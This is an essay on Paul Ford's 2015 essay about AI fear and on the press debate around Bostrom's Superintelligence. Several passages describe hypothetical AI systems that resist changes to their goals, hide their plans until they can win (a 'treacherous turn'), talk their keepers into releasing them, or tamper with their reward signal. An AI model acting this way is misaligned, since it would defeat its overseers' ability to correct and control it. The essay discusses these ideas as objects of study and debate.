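# Paul Ford's 2015 essay "Our Fear of Artificial Intelligence" and the AI-risk debate in the press

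## Bostrom's book and the public warnings, July 2014 to January 2015

MIT Technology Review published Paul Ford's essay "Our Fear of Artificial Intelligence" in February 2015. Ford is a programmer and early blogger who moved into magazine writing. Later that year he wrote "What Is Code?", an explanation of software that took up a whole issue of Bloomberg Businessweek. His February essay is about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the alarm that several famous people had voiced since it came out in July 2014.

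Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat this definition from the book in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) also rules out corporations and the scientific community. Although they outdo any single person at some tasks, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

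Bostrom's conclusion is more guarded than its reputation, since it treats neither an explosion in machine intelligence nor a resulting catastrophe as certain. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, his main thesis is that such an explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of it.

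### The argument, step by step

Bostrom begins with the routes that could lead to a superintelligence. Programmers could write a general-purpose AI, meaning one that can handle most intellectual tasks a person can. Neuroscientists could copy a human brain into software and run it faster than the original. Other possible routes are genetic enhancement, implants that connect brains to computers, and very large networks of people and machines. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book (Brundage, 2015), reports that Bostrom thinks AI is the most plausible route. Software has advantages over brains because its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. Bostrom also argues, borrowing from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably small next to the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, even though people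 picture the first two at opposite ends of a scale.

The next idea is the intelligence explosion, which Bostrom traces to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers sometimes leave out that proviso.

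Bostrom expresses the speed of this process as optimization power, the effort going into improving the system's intelligence, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. Human developers supply the effort at first, but after what he calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises just as fast as effort, intelligence grows at a constant rate.

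The outcome therefore depends heavily on the denominator, and nobody knew how it would behave. Brundage collects some doubts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that machines might run into exponentially growing complexity, as human brains may have already. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds its progress, and found surprisingly little. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull away from everyone else. He saw intelligence as a bundle of many separate skills, with no one place to improve it. Bostrom does not exclude a slow takeoff, but he wants readers to take a fast or moderate one seriously, and his case is most frightening when a single project gets far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale.

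The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends it against the objection that a truly intelligent machine would notice that a silly goal is silly. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The preference may be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan brilliantly and be unable to grasp them. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals engineers will manage to install, so a skeptic can accept it and still expect engineers to do a decent job.

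Bostrom thinks a machine with a strange goal could do harm because it would not keep to itself. He argues that very different final goals give an agent the same instrumental goals. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself. For similar reasons, it will tend to keep its goal unchanged, make itself smarter, improve its technology and gather resources. None of this requires greed or a survival instinct. But an agent may have no reason to expand if it has rivals of similar power, or if expansion uses more resources than it brings in.

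The control problem is how the makers of a superintelligence could ensure that it does what they intend. KIT's map sorts the methods into those that limit what the system can do and those that shape what it is motivated to do. Limits are fragile, and Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a machine on an isolated computer, connected to the outside only by text, might persuade its keepers to release it. Early good behavior also proves little, because an AI too weak to win a conflict might conceal its plan until nobody could resist, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. The problem with shaping motives is that an AI might follow its instructions as worded rather than as intended, like a genie granting a wish. Brundage quotes Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, who warned that an AI instructed to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

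### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known illustration of these ideas comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper, in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake and creates a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. The machine's intelligence does not correct the goal, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, starts the story earlier, with a machine that is not yet very clever. It works out that it could get more paperclips if it were smarter, so it improves its own algorithms. Self-improvement is an instrumental goal here, and the intelligence explosion begins once each improvement makes the next one easier.

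If the programmers now try to change the goal, the machine resists, because a successor that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. Keeping its goal intact has become an instrumental goal. It also acquires resources without limit. It buys clips, steals clips, and eventually turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The control problem is that the programmers specified the wrong goal and, by the time they noticed, could not take it back. Nobody in the story is malicious, including the machine, but humans might threaten its plans and are made of matter it can use.

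Asking for fewer paperclips may not stop an agent from acquiring more resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent keeps checking and acquiring the means to check as long as no alternative is worth more. This argument applies only to an agent that maximizes expected value and for which using resources has no relevant downside. A system with a different design might make its 32 paperclips and stop.

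Although the paperclip story was later used to warn about AI, it first appeared in a paper that favored building a superintelligence soon. Bostrom argued in the paper that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology in war, and that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built one "with great care, as soon as possible".

### When experts expected it

The book could draw on a survey about timing that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the phrase "human-level" and asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines existing, assuming science continued without major disruption.

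Müller and Bostrom sent 549 invitations to four groups and received 170 responses, a rate of 31%. The groups were attendees of a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

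| Group | Responses | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) | "Extremely bad" outcome (mean probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Oxford conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
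| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The overall medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They depend heavily on the conference-goers, who supplied 115 of the 170 responses and had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organized or hosted. The most-cited authors put the even-odds date ten years later, at 2050. They also gave an existential catastrophe a third of the probability that the Oxford group did, so the groups disagreed more about danger than about dates. The 2075 median excludes 28 respondents who answered "never" for the 90% mark; including them would, if anything, make it later.

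People who think the idea confused may also have chosen not to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and a critic of AI for decades, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the non-respondents to reply and got three answers, far too few to settle the matter. An older poll suggests that the results depend heavily on who is asked. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

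The 2012–13 respondents were cautious about an intelligence explosion. If machines reached the level of a typical worker, their median estimate was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years and 75% within thirty. Among the most-cited authors, the figures were 5% and 50%. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to get well-founded predictions. The survey is good evidence only that by 2013 a fair number of specialists thought superintelligence was a real prospect, some decades off.

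### The warnings

In May 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in The Independent that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes a second tweet from that day: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Musk added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Ford quotes the boot loader tweet in a passage that Longreads (2015) reprinted. According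 to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, by October Musk wanted governments to begin regulating AI and said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible.

Hawking made his most famous remark about AI on 2 December 2014, when the BBC asked him about the new system Intel had built to help him speak, which used a basic form of AI. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he answered. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he argued, as Good had, that the machine would redesign itself ever faster and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete. He did not say there why a machine that outpaced people would harm them. Bostrom's two theses about goals are meant to explain that step.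 The same report includes a milder view from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected full AI within a few decades. He admitted that nobody could know whether it would help, ignore or destroy us, but he was betting on a good result.

In January 2015, researchers made their own public statement in an open letter on AI released by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark helped to found. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January, reports over 70 early signatories, including Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The text of the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to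 do". It describes this research as drawing on economics, law and philosophy as well as computer security, and names the end of disease and poverty as possible benefits. It does not call for a halt, a slowdown or a new law, and does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

People with very different expectations could sign a text like that. Bengio signed it despite his doubts about an intelligence explosion. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone thought safety research was worth doing, but only weak evidence that they found Bostrom's argument convincing.

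On 15 January, Musk pledged $10 million to fund the research through a grant program that the institute would run. In the announcement, carried by Robohub as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said he agreed with the leading researchers who thought AI safety was important. Most of the money was for technical work on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015), which counted Musk among its advisers. Brundage notes that $1.5 million of it would go toward a center led by Bostrom.

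Bill Gates was the last to speak up, answering questions from the public on Reddit on 28 January. A user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates wrote. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* quotes his answer in full. He expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, which would be good "if we manage it well", and thought the worry would come a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned". As The Week's *Bill Gates* points out, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, at the company Gates had founded, had said only days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Horvitz had also signed the open letter.

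## What the essay argues, and whether the argument holds

Ford opens with a friend who had been "counting on the singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable. Ford wants to explain where this hope came from and why other people dread the same event.

Ford's history of the field, which Longreads reprinted, starts with Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that people could teach a machine as they teach a child. John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language LISP, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. Over the next two decades researchers tried to make computers recognize images, translate languages and follow ordinary instructions. The public began to imagine computers that could speak and think, "and thus to do evil", as Ford puts it. His examples are the films *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970),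 in which a mainframe brings the world to the brink of nuclear destruction, and *Westworld* (1973), in which androids go crazy and kill people.

The research fell far short of its goals, and funding was scarce during the long "AI winters" that followed. Ford credits a few writers and engineers with keeping the idea alive: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity". They imagined something more ambitious than Turing's humanlike machine. In Ford's summary, they thought that a computer able to devise its own ways of reaching a goal would very likely be capable of introspection. It could then rewrite its software to make itself more intelligent, and before long design its own hardware.

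This is the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965, and the phrase "very likely" obscures a gap in the argument. Deep Blue devised its own ways to win at chess but could not alter its own code. To keep improving itself, a machine would have to be good at AI research specifically, and further improvements would have to remain possible after each one.

The fear in Ford's essay comes from Bostrom's book and the warnings from Hawking and Musk. Ford contrasts these with the AI of 2015 in a passage quoted in Cosmos' *Do we really need to worry about artificial intelligence?* He writes that nobody had a general-purpose AI "or even a clear path to how it could be achieved". Unfamiliar situations could throw off both Siri and Google's driverless cars. Neural networks could learn to spot cats in photos, but they needed hundreds of thousands of examples and were still much less accurate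 than a child.

Ford concludes, "For the civilian, there's no reason to lose sleep over scary robots," because no existing technology was remotely close to superintelligence. But many of the world's largest corporations were investing heavily in more intelligent computers, and a true AI would give any of them an enormous advantage. Ford thinks they should be working out what could go wrong and how to avoid it.

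### Brooks's case for relaxing

The most important skeptic here is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007. A robotics entrepreneur who blogs as Bret quoted a passage about Brooks in *Fear of Intelligence*, posted on 16 February 2015. The passage appears to be Ford's, although the post does not credit it. According to the passage, critics such as Brooks think people who fear a runaway AI misunderstand what computers are doing when we call them smart. On this view, Bostrom's superintelligence is "far in the future and perhaps impossible". This objection does not address how such a machine would behave if someone built one.

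Brooks had made his case on 10 November 2014 on the blog of his company, Rethink Robotics. Robohub published a copy the next day, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). In it, he blamed the alarm on prominent people "who are in tech but not AI" and told readers to relax. He thought those prominent people misunderstood both the progress AI was making and how far away anyone was from building a machine with intentions of its own, good or bad.

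In an extract in *Some AI items* (2014), he acknowledged that deep learning lets a machine "know" (his quotation marks) whether a picture shows a cat, or which part of a jet engine is about to fail. But he considered this only part of being intelligent, and he did not expect faster chips to supply the rest. He compared the problem to flight. People had flown winged machines for over a century, but only very recently had researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT managed to land one on a branch, as birds do constantly. More computing power helped, but the researchers also had to work out the mathematics of stalling.

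Brooks also used Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and the predictions strongly tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made. Brooks concluded that people were guessing. He then predicted that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

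Sotala pointed out the tension in a comment on the post. If nobody knows when human-level AI will come, it might come late or soon, so the study doesn't support confidence that it is far off. Brooks could answer that he based his forecast on decades of building robots, which taught him how much was missing. That is a better basis than a list of old guesses, but some of those guesses came from experts who also had experience to draw on.

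Brooks had a stronger argument against the optimists' dates. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he borrowed the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words such as "think" and "intelligence", into which people pack many meanings. Someone who sees a machine do one clever thing can easily assume it has all the other abilities these words cover. A person who can label a photograph of a cat also knows that cats scratch and dislike water, but a machine that can label the photograph may lack this knowledge.

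### What a capable machine would do

Rob Bensinger answered Brooks in January 2015 in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. He calls the comparison with flight "entirely correct" but says it is aimed at the wrong person. It works against Kurzweil, who expected machines to reach human level around 2029 because computing power was growing exponentially. Bostrom was less confident. He thought the experts in his own survey had put too little probability on late dates, and a 10% chance of no human-level machine by 2075, or even 2100, seemed too low to him. Bostrom and Brooks still disagreed about timing, but less than a reader of the headlines would have guessed.

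Bensinger mainly argues that how soon general-purpose AI arrives and how dangerous it would be are separate questions. He suspects that a reliable general-purpose AI would be much harder to build than an unreliable one. He writes that it would be little comfort to learn that general-purpose AI is 200 years away if a safe version is 250 years away. To explain why security tends to come late, he quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who says that researchers have little interest in securing a capability until someone has shown that it is possible, and that companies see security as a cost.

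Bensinger thought Brooks had the wrong kind of machine in mind when he assessed the danger. Brooks wrote about malevolent AI and argued that nobody could build a machine with that sort of will for a very long time. The philosopher John Searle had gone further in a review of Bostrom's book, arguing that computers are not conscious and so have no real motives, and that the prospect of their rising up to kill us by themselves "is not a real danger".

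Bensinger replied with Searle's own example, Deep Blue. Searle denied that it literally played chess, since it was not conscious, but it still beat Kasparov. Bensinger's other example is the financial firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of defective code in its trading software. The case shows that software can do great damage without malice, by efficiently doing something its programmers did not intend. But it does not show that software would resist correction, and Bostrom needs his argument about instrumental goals for that step.

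The psychologist Steven Pinker did address the danger. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people who expect robots to seize power are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Bostrom agrees with the first point, which is close to his orthogonality thesis. They disagree about instrumental goals, which Bostrom expects even in a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Pinker's remark about male psychology does not answer that argument, because it does not assume that the machine desires power for its own sake.

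Pinker was writing for Edge, an online magazine that had invited replies to a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In the talk, *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) asked listeners to imagine cheap 3D-printed drones that kill people. He argued that it makes no difference whether terrorists or an algorithm send them out, because society has to control the drones either way, and that talk of AI distracts from that job. This is a sensible way to think about a weapon that people already know about, but it is less helpful against the kind of system Bostrom describes, which can find means that nobody had thought to control. Lanier also reassured his audience that no algorithm was yet good enough to run the drones, so his reassurance relied partly on timing.

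Another reply came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He took the risk seriously, so the dispute was not simply between a philosopher and engineers. Russell was one of the three scientists who had written with Hawking in The Independent in May 2014. He was still worried in 2016, when he and Allan Dafoe defended Bostrom's book against a critic in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

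Russell was concerned about machines that make high-quality decisions, whether or not they are conscious. If a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. Changing those other variables doesn't affect the objective, so even a tiny gain in the objective can justify a huge change in them. For example, a driving system programmed only to minimize journey time would put pedestrians in any amount of danger to save a second. Russell compares this to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

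The harm from a bad objective depends on how much the system can affect. A weak optimizer with a bad objective is a nuisance that its owner can fix. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system would have the instrumental goals that Bostrom describes. This argument does not depend on when someone builds such a system.

Russell also challenged Brooks on timing in the same contribution, "Of Myths and Moonshine". On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Russell concluded that only hours may separate an expert's "impossible" from the discovery that overturns it, whereas Brooks had suggested centuries.

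The story is good evidence against trusting experts who confidently say something will never happen, but weaker evidence that AI might arrive suddenly. Szilard had an idea within hours, but he did not demonstrate uranium fission until March 1939, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. Still, twelve years from idea to bomb is a short time to prepare. Plenty of experts have also dismissed ideas as moonshine and been right, but their stories are rarely retold. Russell himself wrote that none of this proves AI will be the end of the world.

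### How long preparation takes

Ford's evidence about Siri and cats is only about how many years away a dangerous machine is. Whether it is safe to wait also depends on how many years the safety research needs. If the research will take longer than the machine takes to arrive, it has to start before the machine looks close.

A rough calculation illustrates this, using the 10% and 50% dates from Müller and Bostrom's survey: 2022 and 2040 for the whole group, and 2024 and 2050 for the most-cited authors. It assumes that the necessary research takes 20 years, a figure invented for illustration.

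| If preparation takes 20 years | All respondents | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Latest start to finish by the 10% date | 2002 | 2004 |
| Latest start to finish by the 50% date | 2020 | 2030 |
| Chance the machines come first, starting in 2015 | 39% | 27% |
| Chance the machines come first, starting in 2020 | 50% | 35% |

The percentages are calculated as if the probability rises in a straight line between the two dates. Research that begins in 2015 ends in 2035, which is 13 of the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, so the chance that it finishes too late is 10 + 40 × 13/18, or about 39%. Even with the more cautious group's dates, there is more than a one-in-four chance that the work is unfinished when it is needed.

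These figures are fragile, partly because they come from treating the medians of many people's answers as one person's forecast. They also concern machines that match a typical worker, and the respondents thought superintelligence might take decades more, which would leave extra time. Most of all, the figures depend on the assumption that the research would take 20 years. If five years were enough, research begun in 2015 would finish before even the 10% date. But nobody in 2015 knew how long the work would take, and they couldn't infer it from the weakness of existing AI.

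Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, later made the same inference without Ford's qualification. He argued in Scientific American that AI had developed gradually and that no prediction of apocalypse had ever come true, so people had "plenty of time" to build in fail-safes. The failed predictions are less reassuring than they sound, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

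Ford is more careful, because he asks the companies to prepare. The first half of his conclusion is also reasonable if it only means that worrying at night does no good. His division of labor is the weak part, because it leaves the preparation to the companies that stand to gain most from building advanced AI first, and Fisher's point about costs suggests that they would underinvest in safety. Civilians are also voters, and some of them run governments, universities and foundations. They could pay for research or ask for rules without worrying at night.

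### The case for waiting

Skeptics can argue that work on an unknown design may be wasted, which is a better reply than "nothing is close". An engineer who wrote safety rules for flying machines in 1850 might have covered balloons and flapping wings in detail and left out the stall. On the forum where *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* appeared, one reader argued that safety research was "probably mostly premature" because researchers were still fundamental leaps away from understanding how to build strong AI. Another reader also expected AI in the far future, but refused to relax because there was so much to do. They roughly agreed about dates but disagreed about how much early work would be worth.

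The calculation can also allow for early work being less useful. Suppose the machines arrive in 2040, the design becomes clear in 2030, and a year of work before then is worth only a fifth of a year afterwards. By 2040, someone who starts in 2015 has done the equivalent of 13 years' useful work, only three more than someone who waits until 2030. If early work is worth half as much as later work, the early starter reaches 17.5 years, and waiting looks much worse.

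Bensinger thought some early work would last, and he pointed to cryptographers who, before anyone had a large quantum computer, had made progress on codes that should withstand one. The comparison is only partly fair, because mathematicians already knew which calculations a quantum computer would do well, while nobody had an equivalent description of a superintelligence. Russell's argument about neglected variables is probably the best candidate for lasting work, because it applies to anything that optimizes an objective. A skeptic could still doubt that future AI would have one clear objective.

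The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a more confident version of the reply in *Don't worry about superintelligence*. He expects progress in AI to bring a solution to the control problem, and he thinks it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will find one. He accepts that some existential threat remains, but he does not want fear of a very improbable disaster to delay AI's benefits.

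Agar's position requires enough time between learning how the machine works and losing control of it. Bret, the robotics blogger, gave two reasons to expect that time. He argued that a machine cannot discover new things by thinking alone and has to run experiments, which are slow and which people could see and stop. He also thought that returns to intelligence fall off steeply. He put the complexity of a problem with ten factors that all affect one another at 10 factorial, so an eleventh factor would make it eleven times as hard. The second argument implies that scientists could not handle such problems either, but they regularly do so by breaking them into parts. The first is stronger, at least for discoveries that need physical experiments, though it assumes that people would recognize a dangerous experiment. Bostrom challenges that assumption with his treacherous turn, which would give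 those who are waiting no signal to start.

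## Reception and the press framing of AI risk in 2015

Few people seem to have written about Ford's essay, and those who did used it for opposite purposes. Neither Bostrom nor Brooks appears to have answered it in print.

Longreads, a site that recommends long magazine articles, ran an excerpt from the essay on 18 February 2015. Its editors included the history of AI and the warnings from Hawking and Musk, but left out Ford's advice that civilians need not worry much. People who read only the excerpt probably came away more frightened than those who read the whole essay.

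The science magazine Cosmos presented the essay as "a reality check" and told readers that Ford thought there was nothing to worry about yet. But the passage it quoted ends with Ford urging large companies to work out what could go wrong. Cosmos also contrasted Ford with Bostrom, who had told the magazine in an interview that he wished there was "less of a rush", because researchers were still a long way from translating ethics into algorithms. The two views are compatible, since Ford was describing how far off intelligent machines were and Bostrom was describing how long the work on ethics would take.

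The robotics blogger Bret wrote *Fear of Intelligence* shortly after sitting on a panel where the audience's questions convinced him that some people were really scared. He used Ford's passage about Rodney Brooks to show that he was not alone in finding the fear absurd, and joked that predicting catastrophe must help Bostrom get funding. His commenters soon changed the subject to lifelike Japanese robots and whether anyone needs a self-driving car.

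On the worried side of the debate, Galef (2015), in *April 2015 Newsletter*, recommended an MIT Technology Review article to the Future of Life Institute's subscribers as "a compelling overview". Galef doesn't name the article or its author but says it features *Superintelligence* and the institute's open letter, which fits Ford's essay. If it is the same article, the letter's organizers did not take it as an attack.

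The reading list for a fall 2019 course, Ethics and Governance of AI, included Ford's *Our Fear of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The reading list used the original title, but one index lists the same text as "Are We Smart Enough to Control Artificial Intelligence?", which may be a second headline from the magazine.

Tim Urban's long introduction to superintelligence, a series for the blog Wait But Why, got a much livelier response that February. MetaFilter's *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015) is a crowded forum thread about it. One commenter noted that the line on Urban's graph shot straight up as soon as it reached the part that was "all made up". Another compared worrying about AI to worrying that a long enough grocery list would do the shopping by itself. A third defended the series, arguing that its machines do exactly what people tell them, so people should be careful what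 they ask for. Even Bret's post appears to take its definitions of AI from Urban, and more of the post is about those definitions than about Ford.

### Outsiders against researchers

Ford's essay contrasts famous people from outside AI, who are worried, with people who work in AI, who are not. This framing was common in 2015 coverage, and Popular Science had already used it in January.

The magazine's first complaint was about other journalists. In the middle of the month, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, which one of the magazine's writers posted on the forum Slashdot as malachiorion (2015), accused the media of misinterpreting the Future of Life Institute's letter. The writer had spoken to the institute and to a researcher who had contributed to it. Payne (2015), in *An open letter to everyone tricked into fearing AI*, passed on to Robohub's readers a line saying that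 the real question for 2015 was who would protect mankind from "its willfully ignorant journalists". Readers could check the charge of misinterpretation against the institute's letter, which does not mention extinction, but the charge that reporters misread it on purpose is much harder to support.

At the end of January, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) called Gates, Musk and Hawking an "anti-artificial-intelligence dream team". The writer interviewed four people who worked on machine learning: Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, the founders of the startup Vicarious; Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio. The writer took more care than most of the press, choosing them for their experience rather than their known opinions and running their answers almost unedited.

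The headline was still stronger than the researchers' answers. The writer found that they agreed on timing, in that none of them expected superintelligence to take them by surprise. LeCun said Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons was exaggerated but had also been misinterpreted. Bengio had signed the open letter.

Musk had written that the leading AI companies were taking great steps to ensure safety, and he had invested in Vicarious to keep an eye on the field. The Popular Science writer asked Vicarious what it was doing to guard against superintelligence and learned that it was doing nothing. The article presented this as a reason to relax, but a reader who thought superintelligence possible could just as well have found it alarming.

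*Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), published in Fortune on 5 March, divided the debate into two camps. It placed Gates, Hawking and Musk in one and quoted five people from the other. Three of the five worked on machine intelligence: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Michael Littman of Brown University, and Jeff Hawkins, who had co-founded Palm Computing and then an AI company, Numenta. The other two were David Autor, an economist at MIT, and Deborah Johnson, who taught applied ethics at the University of Virginia.

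Autor and Johnson were answering different questions. Autor thought commentators overstated how far machines would replace human workers, which could be true even if Bostrom was right about extinction. Johnson discussed who is responsible when an autonomous drone fires on someone, and pointed out that people still design the drone and decide to rely on it.

Hawkins flatly denied that there would be an intelligence explosion. But he was speaking of "the coming decades", and added that people could easily change direction if new threats appeared, which assumes that they would notice in time. Horvitz did not expect people to lose control of AI, partly because he expected them to be "very proactive" in how they deployed it. His confidence therefore depended partly on somebody doing the work that the other camp was asking for.

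In April, Quanta Magazine published *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who was worried about its risks. According to the interview, he had drafted the open letter and was the first to sign it. Musk was the 37th. The interviewer focused mostly on how to make machines safe, so Russell could discuss research instead of having to justify his concern.

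Russell's main proposal was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a score and looks for behavior that raises it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches people and tries to infer what score they are trying to raise. A household robot might see its owner get up, make coffee and then look happy, and conclude that coffee is part of a good morning. It would also have to learn many other human values. Russell gave the example of a robot with a gap in its values that finds the fridge empty and puts the cat in the oven for the children's dinner.

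Russell also wanted proof that a machine would keep the goals people gave it. He thought this would be fairly easy to prove for DQN, the DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games from the score and the screen, because DQN can act only inside the game. It is harder to prove that a machine able to act in the real world would never tamper with the console that reports the score. There may be no general proof for programs that rewrite themselves, because Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Russell did not know whether this limit would matter in practice.

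He did not think human-level AI was necessarily remote, either. One missing piece was the ability to plan in large steps, such as "book a flight", instead of individual muscle movements. If researchers solved that and one or two similar problems, he was not sure any major obstacle would remain. Brooks, who had also spent his career in the field, would have disputed this.

The Economist covered the subject in May. According to a blogger's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), its briefing described the state of the art and argued that people were too scared, largely because they feared the unknown. In support, the reviewer cited Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and worked at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng called talk of "evil killer robots" an unnecessary distraction, because software was becoming more intelligent without becoming sentient. This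 is close to Searle's objection and has the same weakness, because the machine Bostrom describes could be dangerous without being conscious.

### Scott Alexander's list

Some people complained at the time that this coverage misrepresented the field. In January MIRI had warned against two stereotypes, the mad scientist with a robot army and the naive technophobe who fears one. On 24 May, Krakovna (2015) objected in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates. She recommended Scott Alexander's new Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

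Alexander had followed the subject since about 2007, when people usually dismissed the danger by saying that only "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. He wrote that after Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke up, people said instead that no real expert believed in it. He thought journalists kept going back to the same few skeptics. His latest example was an article on the blog Marginal Revolution in which Ramez Naam asked what "actual AI researchers" thought.

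Naam quoted Littman's remark, which Fortune had printed in March, that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic. Littman's university, Brown, reported the quotation in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015). Brown's notice has only this reassuring sentence, but in Fortune Littman had first listed dangers he did take seriously, including trading algorithms that crash the economy and power grids that overreact and cut off whole regions.

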